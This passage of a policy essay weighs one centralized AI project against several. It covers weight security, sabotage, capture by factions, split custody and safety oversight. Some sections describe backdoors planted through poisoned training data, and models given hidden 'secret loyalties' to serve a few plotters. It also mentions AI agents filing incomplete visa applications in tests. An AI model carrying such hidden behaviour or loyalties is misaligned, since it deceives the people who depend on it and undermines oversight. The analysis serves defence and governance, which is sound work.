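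Spreading out works better for answering users' questions than for training, because splitting a single training run between distant sites requires extremely fast connections. It also does little to hide the sites. Oracle won't disclose the locations of all its Gulf data centers for fear of attack, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). But Iran had already published a map of the Emirati campus, and two people confirmed to Reuters that it showed the correct location, which had not been public.

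### Sabotage that nobody notices

A data center fire is obvious, but tampering with training data or code can be hard to detect. It can leave a model that works less well than it should, or one with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a secret cue. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training involves randomness and its results are hard to predict, so a disappointing model doesn't prove an attack. They compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

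There is no public evidence that a state has sabotaged a frontier model, but the Chinese company ByteDance has accused an insider of sabotaging a smaller project. In 2024 it fired an intern who, it said, had maliciously interfered with a research team's model training, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

Independent teams can compare results, which helps them detect sabotage. Suppose three teams train similar models whose test scores vary by about 2 points (one standard deviation) without any sabotage. The teams investigate any model that scores about 5 points below the average of the other two, a rule that wrongly flags a given team about 2 percent of the time. If sabotage lowers one team's score by 8 points, this check detects it about 90 percent of the time. If sabotage lowers the score by only 2 points, the detection rate falls to 12 percent. Real teams use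 different methods, which makes small losses even harder to detect.

Test scores won't reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it sees the trigger. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. If three teams collect their own data, a saboteur has to poison all three datasets. If they download the same dataset, all three models may have the same backdoor, and comparing them would show nothing unusual.

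Shared code has the same effect, because an altered library can weaken every team's training equally and leave no healthy model for comparison. Performers also need somebody outside their own team to check their work, as one anthrax recipient did by testing samples that the Army had declared dead. They have to be allowed to compare results too, because performers kept in separate compartments can't notice that one of their results is wrong.

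## Does spreading the work prevent capture by one faction?

Spreading the work among many performers protects against capture only if they can act independently of whoever pays them. Capture means that one company, agency or political faction gains control of a program's models, money and staff and uses them for its own ends. The people who run a program already have that control, so they could misuse the program more easily than a saboteur, who has to break in or hide among the staff.

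### What a single project would control

Several companies now have comparable frontier models, and each limits what the others can get away with. A single Western project would have no such rival. Forethought's best guess is that one project would be worse than several, mainly because of the power it would hold, though it calls the question very uncertain.

If a single project did the work, outsiders would probably get less use of advanced AI. A company with competitors has to sell good products cheaply to survive, whereas a monopoly can keep its best model for itself. Anyone can now download a model four to six months behind the best, and a project with the whole country's computing power might be able to widen that gap.

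Forethought also expects a single project to have closer ties to the executive branch, because the president can pay much more attention to one project than to five. The project could draw on the government's money and legal powers, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

### How a small group could seize power

Someone who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to control the streets and officials to carry out orders. Any of them can refuse or warn the intended victims. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, and that this could lend itself to coups. A plotter with enough capable AI would need far fewer willing people, especially if nobody else had AI good enough to resist.

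The plotters might not need to control the AI openly. A model has a secret loyalty if its makers trained it to serve a few people while appearing to serve everyone. A few engineers could add the loyalty late in training and hide it behind a backdoor. If government agencies then used the model for daily work, it could secretly serve the plotters inside each agency.

There is no public evidence that anyone has built a model with a secret loyalty. Researchers have made models produce gibberish on cue by planting documents in their training data, which is much simpler than pursuing a political goal unnoticed. But Forethought thinks a single project could probably hide a secret loyalty more easily than one of several could, because fewer independent experts could find it. Even with several projects, rivals' experts couldn't check a model that a company kept for itself or for the military.

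Another danger is that a small group could plot in secret. Under the leak formula, if each person has a 0.1 percent chance of talking in a given year, a plot known to 1,000 people has a 99 percent chance of coming out within five years, while a plot known to 20 has about a 10 percent chance. The real chances could be higher, because people may be readier to expose a coup than an ordinary research secret. But the more work AI does, the fewer people a plot needs. The compartments and threats of prosecution that protect model weights also make it harder for honest employees to notice or report a plot.

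### Many performers, one paymaster

The Genesis Mission has 342 institutions but only one main funder, the Department of Energy. A faction that controlled the department could reward the teams that cooperated and drop the others. Genesis isn't building frontier models, so controlling it would bring limited power, but a frontier program could have the same structure.

A government can steer performers in several ways, and each requires a different protection.

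| Means of control | How a faction could use it | What would protect a performer |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | End the awards of uncooperative teams | Other sources of money |
| Clearances | Shut out researchers who object | An appeal outside the program |
| Computing power | Supply favored performers first | Its own chips, or several suppliers |
| Publication | Classify or block unwelcome results | A contractual right to publish |
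| Government purchases | Blacklist a company's products | Other customers and independent courts |

The risk of capture therefore depends on how many organizations can make their own decisions. Suppose a faction has a 20 percent chance of capturing any one project, independent of its chances with the others. The table compares four arrangements, using invented numbers.

| Arrangement | What the faction must control | Chance of success |
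|---|---|---|
| One project | That project | 20% |
| Five equal, independent projects | At least three | 6% |
| The same five with one paymaster, whom the faction has a 10% chance of controlling | The paymaster or at least three projects | 15% |
| Five projects, any of which could seize power alone | Any one | 67% |

A shared funder removes most of the benefit of having five projects. If one project could overpower the rest, having five is much worse than having one, because a faction gets five chances to capture a project. Spreading the work therefore prevents capture only while the projects stay close enough in ability to resist each other.

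Forethought suggests that a government could keep rivals close to the leader by requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The government could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) of its best model. At recent growth rates, a tenfold gap is about ten months of progress. Open-weight models are already closer than that, so the second rule would matter only if the leader pulled away. Selling weights would also give thieves more copies to steal.

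### The Super Intelligence Force

The US government has recently brought several of these means of control closer together. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Trump has told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group.

Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists three other members of the Super Intelligence Force: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days, until about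 February 1, 2027, to recommend what role the government should play.

The Force has a modest formal role. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Force will consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents under existing authorities. It isn't a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes, and the administration hasn't announced any power for it to license models, award grants or fine companies.

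But its members have considerable power in their own jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and his office sets government-wide policy on security clearances. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Michael helps decide what technology the military develops. A company that displeased one of them might struggle to get fair treatment from the others. There is no public evidence that the Force has pressured companies this way.

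On October 17, Clayton said Americans wanted the government to be the "cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton cited Anthropic's AI agents as an example, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations patch their systems. An office that received every report would know more about each company than that company's rivals did, and this office would answer directly to the White House.

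The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5 as its main contact for Clayton's group. Under the memo that set up the task force, prosecutors should notify it, when it asks, before they open AI investigations or seek charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This could stop two offices from pursuing the same case. It also gives political appointees an early chance to interfere, either to protect a friendly company or to pursue a critical one, though it doesn't give them a veto.

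On December 3, members of the Force met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, by which time independent board committees should also have met to review compliance. These commitments remain voluntary, so the deadlines put public pressure on the companies but give the government no new legal power.

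A commentary in Il Giornale, an Italian newspaper, compares the Force to the Manhattan Project and argues that Trump has taken the technology out of ordinary politics and shut out Congress, at least for now. The comparison is too strong, because Groves ran laboratories and factories while Clayton's group coordinates agencies. The point about Congress is more serious. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

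Congress knows about the Force and can hold hearings, pass laws or withhold money. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate what the AI companies have been doing. A Congress controlled by the other party can check the executive, whether the program has one performer or 300, if it can find out what the program is doing.

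### Can a company refuse?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best current test of a company's independence. Anthropic refused to drop its concerns that the military might use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government labeled it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems.

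Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk label in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule. The Pentagon can therefore stop its contractors from using Claude in their defense work, although other agencies can still buy it (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

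The courts heard Anthropic's case and ruled partly in its favor, but they didn't stop the government from punishing it for refusing. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it has many other customers. A university team that depended on a single federal award would find it much harder to refuse.

Having several developers can also make a refusal less effective. A government that wants an AI system for surveillance needs only one capable company to agree. If five companies each independently have an even chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is about 3 percent. Bostrom makes a similar point about commercial products, noting that if one company declines to make something harmful, a competitor may make it instead. Having several developers is thus a good safeguard against a company that tries to dominate the government, because the government can switch suppliers, but a weaker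 one against a government that wants help abusing its power.

The appeals judges upheld the label because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. They accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter the model to block military uses the department considered authorized. They had no reason to doubt the company's motives, but held that these didn't matter.

The Pentagon's fear is similar to the fear of secret loyalties, because in both cases a developer can shape what a model will do after someone else comes to depend on it. Unlike a secret loyalty, a disclosed restriction gives the buyer a chance to object or go elsewhere. A program could require developers to disclose every restriction and let outside experts look for hidden ones, without forcing companies to accept every use.

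Those experts also need to be free to publish. The 1985 directive on fundamental research gives American universities some protection, but a company that lends them a model can still demand a say over what they publish.

### The case for a single project

Having several projects protects against capture only while they compete. If five companies agreed to share power, or each made a private bargain with the same president, the public would have little more protection than under a single project. Five executives can reach an agreement more easily than 50, and the meetings that help companies coordinate on safety also give them chances to collude. Competition law discourages collusion, but the administration in power decides how strictly to enforce it.

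A private company may also be harder to check than a public body. Congress can summon an agency's head and cut its budget, inspectors general can search its files, and citizens can request its records. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year, and developers still decide most of what outside evaluators may see. But a public body loses most of this advantage if its project is secret, because citizens can't obtain classified records and only a few members of Congress may learn enough to ask good questions. Such a project could be as secretive as a private company and also have the powers of a state.

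The strongest version of a single project would have limits from the start. Forethought describes one that would do only the initial, most expensive stage of training and test the resulting models for safety. It would have to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. The law could also bar the project from lobbying, buying political advertising or investing in media companies.

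This would spread the use of AI without creating many copies of the most dangerous weights, but whoever controlled the project could later change the terms or cut off companies they disliked. Forethought thinks the limits would be easier to undo than competition, because they would depend on policy. A company that stops competing loses customers, whatever its leaders intend.

Legislators could make such limits harder to undo by putting them in a statute, giving outside companies the right to sue, and placing some of the computing power under a separate agency, since each step adds another body that can refuse to go along. Forethought says it hasn't seen a plan robust enough to hold once the project becomes extremely powerful, though it concedes that one might exist. It also thinks that how well the arrangement is designed matters much more than whether there is one project or several.

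### Spreading ownership instead of work

Bostrom proposes an open global investment model, which would divide control through shares. One or more AGI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, and operate under rules set by the country where they are based. He thinks the present system already roughly resembles this. He wants to give powerful people in many countries a personal stake in the companies' independence, so that they would resist a government that tried to seize one.

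The plan adds several barriers to seizure. The host government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company would place some data centers abroad, where other governments could take them over if the host broke its promises. Bostrom also mentions a system that would let a specified number of parties jointly disable critical hardware remotely. Such a system would be an obvious target for saboteurs.

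Bostrom argues that his model could be fairer than a national project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal share in a US government project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's people. He estimates a lower coefficient, 0.90 to 0.92, for ownership of the world's stocks.

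These numbers are a better measure of who would get the profits than of who would make the decisions. Bostrom suggests that a company might give Class A shares one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000, and that some Class C shares could go to founders. If 1 percent of the shares were Class C, 9 percent Class B and 90 percent Class A, the Class C holders would cast about 85 percent of the votes. A few founders could therefore control a company with millions of owners. Bostrom says the voting numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread too, so the outcome would depend on details his proposal leaves open.

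Bostrom leaves open whether one company or several would do the work. If one company did it, the government could help it by hindering its competitors and letting it buy them, which would remove the rivals that Forethought considers an important safeguard. Shareholders would then have to provide that safeguard, but they vote on directors and major decisions, and few could detect a secret loyalty in a model.

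Ownership also does little to protect a company from pressure that stops short of seizure. The Pentagon punished Anthropic without taking any of its property, and the promises Bostrom proposes against nationalization and punitive taxes wouldn't have prevented the punishment. A government could go further by withholding chips or opening investigations. Shareholders might then press the company to give in because the dispute was costing them money.

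## Which arrangements combine central security with many performers?

A government could keep a model's weights at one guarded site and let many performers use the model from outside. It could also let a few companies hold complete copies if they all met the same strict security standard. Or several governments could each keep a part of the weights that is useless without the other parts. Dividing a company's shares among millions of people doesn't settle who holds the weights.

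### One guarded model, many users

Anthropic's restricted Mythos program lets outsiders use a model they can't copy. Its users have found thousands of software flaws, which shows that this kind of access can support valuable work. But researchers who want to study the model itself often need more than its answers.

| Access | What a researcher can do | What remains out of reach | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
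| Questions and answers | Measure abilities and test safeguards | Why the model gave an answer | Distillation |
| Retraining on request | Test whether safeguards survive further training | The changed weights | A version without safeguards |
| Running code beside the weights | Examine the model's internal calculations | Bulk records of those calculations | Code that smuggles out data |
| A copy of the weights | Any experiment the researcher can afford | Nothing | Theft |

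The most detailed plan for running outsiders' code safely comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that drew on security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. It published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. The standard would require model weights to be kept in "weight enclaves", sealed parts of a network with no internet connection. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed could run there. Training, retraining and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal calculations do, would all take place in the enclaves.

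Researchers would work on the rest of the isolated network, which could extend to offices in other cities, so a university team could study a model held a thousand miles away. But the team's office would have to meet construction rules based on those for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, and anyone working there without an escort would need the highest of five levels of vetting. A dozen performers could perhaps manage this, but the Genesis Mission's 342 institutions probably could not.

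The draft also calls for a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave. If the weights fill two terabytes and at most ten gigabytes can leave each day, a thief who controlled the exit would need 200 days to get the whole file out. Ten gigabytes is enough for more than a billion words of answers, so the limit would barely affect researchers who only ask questions.

The limit would affect interpretability researchers much more. If a model represents each token by about 33 kilobytes of numbers at each layer, recording one layer while the model reads a million tokens produces about 33 gigabytes, more than three days of the whole program's allowance. Researchers would have to analyze the recordings inside the enclave and take out only summaries.

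RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about such limits in 2024. Some thought the limits could prevent theft without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The example suggests that the disruption depends largely on the kind of research.

RAND also judged that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A program therefore can't offer its strongest model to hundreds of teams online and also claim SL5 protection. It could reserve that model for a few vetted teams on the isolated network and give everyone else online access to an older one.

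Whoever holds the weights would also decide which experiments to run, so researchers would need a right of appeal outside the program.

### Can several projects reach the highest security levels?

Hadshar's estimate that the US government could bring two to five projects to SL4, and maybe SL5, was optimistic when she made it. RAND had written earlier in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts also disagreed about what SL4 required. Some believed the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

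Sella Nevo, who had worked on RAND's study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that there was still no facility that could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top operations of the strongest states. He proposed a national program to build the missing technology over two to three years. He wanted the government to begin with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, then build full-scale facilities that it would own and operate with companies, much as it does the national laboratories. He put the cost at tens of billions of dollars but didn't specify how many sites that would buy.

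RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for SL5 sites that the government could build now with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, and strictly separates the parts of the system. Its drawbacks are limited connectivity, software that operators can't freely change, and tight restrictions on who can enter. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

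This is progress since 2024, but the sites would only run finished models. Fixed software would seriously hamper training, because researchers constantly change their code. RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototypes, so the claim that proven technology is enough has yet to be demonstrated at a working site.

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to protect training as well by 2028 or 2029, and to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues leave several major questions open:

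- Private companies may not be able to vet employees thoroughly enough without government help.
- Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect poisoned training data from a skilled attacker.
- Encrypted connections between distant sites may not be safe enough for weights. If companies have to carry large transfers on storage devices, training one model across several sites may be impractical.

SL5 for even one training site therefore looks unlikely before 2028, and SL4 is a more realistic minimum for several projects until then.

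Each of several projects also needs better security than a single project would for the overall risk to be the same. If a single project has a 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a year, each of two independent projects must reduce its own chance to about 2.5 percent, and each of five to about 1 percent.

A security floor also needs someone to enforce it. RAND has outlined four possible systems. The government could impose standards on developers of high-risk models, or approve developers before federal agencies buy from them. An industry consortium could certify its members, or companies could regulate themselves with more intelligence and technical help from the government.

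Defense contractors' record is evidence against self-regulation. Federal approval would have little influence over a company that doesn't need government customers, and a consortium would depend on its member companies being strict with one another. Mandatory standards avoid these problems, but applying them to every developer would probably require a new law.

The standards are still in draft. In February 2026, FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a think tank's study of existing rules, found that nobody had yet developed an AI-specific standard. In July, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) offered basic recommendations for public comment. The agenda for a workshop at NIST (2026) that month included a proposed SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 draft and a framework from CAISI.

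Delaying a security floor is expensive because companies are building data centers now. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that it is simpler and cheaper to include security from the start, and that some features can't be added later. A floor set after five companies have finished their sites could require them to rebuild.

### Splitting custody of the weights

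Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that nine countries build AGI together: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part. Forethought published the proposal in January 2026 as unfinished work that it doesn't currently plan to continue.

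A footnote suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which lets a chosen number of custodians restore a secret together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the system picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The custodians receive the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can trace it back to x = 0 and read off 7. A custodian who has only the 11 can't recover the secret, because a line through that point could have any height at x = 0. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that a custodian can't infer even the secret's rough size from a single number.

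Each part is as large as the secret, which is awkward when the secret is several terabytes of model weights. It is easier to encrypt the weights and split only the short key. The project can then keep copies of the encrypted file in several places, because a thief can't read it without the key.

Suppose three custodians each hold one part of the weights, and any two parts are enough to reconstruct them. Each year, each custodian has a 5 percent chance of having its part stolen and a 20 percent chance of losing it in an accident or attack, all independently. The chance that a thief gets at least two parts is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. The project loses the weights if it loses at least two parts, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10 percent.

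| How the project keeps the weights | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| One complete copy | 5% | 20% |
| Three complete copies | 14% | 0.8% |
| Three parts, any two restore them | 0.7% | 10% |
| Three parts, all three needed | 0.01% | 49% |
| Five parts, any three restore them | 0.1% | 6% |
| Nine parts, any six restore them | 0.0001% | 9% |

Unlike extra complete copies, two-of-three custody is safer than a single copy against both theft and loss. But the very small probabilities assume that custodians fail independently. If all three use the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw in it exposes every part, the chance of theft rises from 0.7 to 1.7 percent. A custodian that refuses to cooperate has the same effect as one that has lost its part.

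### Why split custody doesn't protect a model in use

A split key protects the weights only while nobody is using them. To run the model, the custodians have to combine enough parts of the key to decrypt the file and load it into a data center's chips. A popular model runs day and night, so a complete set of weights is in use somewhere nearly all the time. A thief would attack that site rather than the custodians. Split custody is therefore most useful for backups, retired models and models that the project has decided are too dangerous to run.

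Confidential computing could narrow the gap. It protects data in use with special hardware that can prove which program it is running, according to an industry definition cited by Anthropic. Custodians could withhold their parts of the key until the hardware proves it is running the agreed program. But the weights are still unencrypted inside the protected hardware while the model runs, as the testing company Irregular explains.

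The hardware is improving. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts all the connections among its 72 graphics processors and 36 central processors, which protects weights as they move between chips. Thiergart and colleagues also want tamper protection for the processors and memory, because the data there is unencrypted during calculation. They note that chip makers' security guarantees generally exclude physical attacks, which a state could attempt.

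Forethought would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centers, so a government that seized a running model might not be able to keep using it. If each member could shut everything down alone, and each had a 2 percent chance a year of doing so wrongly, there would be a 17 percent chance a year of at least one wrongful shutdown. In another version, each country would own some of the chips and could destroy only those, which would limit the damage from one bad decision.

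Custody also divides power less than it seems to. Under the draft treaty, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds, so the United States could block any of them by itself. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them, so if every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly all of them or some support from later members to pass a major decision. The arrangement would make it harder for an American faction to use the project for a coup, but it wouldn't let the allies run the project.

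### Safety rules for the center

All these arrangements leave somebody able to train a dangerous model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed seven safety features for a project under direct government control. She drew on interviews with experts and took no position on whether the government should centralize the work.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every few months, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability from a prepared list. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

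Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could stop a training run by asking one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model couldn't persuade them to keep the run going. The person who asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it to internal reviewers. If the reviewers found the threat credible, the case would go to a senior official and the project's board, which would have the final say on when to resume.

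Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power, but the damage is limited if longer pauses need senior approval. If 1,000 employees could pause the work and each wrongly did so for an hour once every five years, the project would lose about 200 hours, or 2 percent, of each year.

The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would establish its authority in law. It would vote at fixed checkpoints, including before the main training run, before staff start using the model, and before the model gets access to new systems. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

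Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects the project to need pauses. A government that had set up the project to beat China would then be under great pressure to overrule the board. The board's independence would depend heavily on who could appoint and dismiss its members.

She also wants a formal way for both government employees and contractors to dispute safety decisions, which matters especially when many performers are involved. Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements and a representative can speak for someone who wants to stay anonymous. Contractors already have some legal protection if they report a "substantial and specific danger", but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree. She would protect anyone who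 reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Her remaining proposals cover internal audits, plans for crises such as stolen weights or an attempted seizure of power, technology for verifying international agreements, and limits on research by AI systems.

She thinks a single project has an advantage because it can set one threshold for pausing, whereas competing companies feel pressure to relax theirs. A government with several projects could get some of the same benefit. Forethought suggests requiring a central body's approval before any company trains a significantly more capable model. The companies would still compete to build products and find each other's mistakes.

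### The arrangements compared

The table compares these arrangements with a single closed project and with open grants, which fund many teams that publish their research and hold no frontier weights. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Arrangement | Leak to a rival state | Wide proliferation | Safety oversight | Sabotage and accidents | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single closed project | Medium risk: one site to guard, but an obvious target | Low risk: criminals would struggle against the best defenses | Mixed: one site to inspect, but the government can classify the findings | High risk: one attack can stop the work | High risk: no domestic rival can resist |
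| Shared access to one model | Medium risk: few people can copy the weights, but users can distill the model | Low to medium risk: intruders may use the model until someone cuts them off | Fairly good: one model to inspect, though users need monitoring | High risk: everyone depends on one site | High risk: whoever holds the weights controls access |
| A few complete projects above a security floor | Medium to high risk: a spy needs only one of them | Low risk if every project meets the floor, high if one doesn't | Mixed: more sites to inspect, but rivals expose each other's failures | Low to medium risk: the others can carry on, unless they share a supplier | Lower risk while the projects stay independent and close in ability |
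| One project with split custody | Low risk for stored weights, medium for those in use | Low risk: a thief needs several parts or the running model | Fairly good: several governments can demand answers | Medium risk: backups survive, but the chips may not | Medium risk: a faction needs several custodians, unless it seizes the running model |
| Open grants | High risk for methods, which teams publish; none for frontier weights, which they don't hold | High for methods, though users still need chips and data | Weak: hundreds of sites, though most do harmless work | Low risk: no site is essential | Medium risk: many teams, but often one paymaster |
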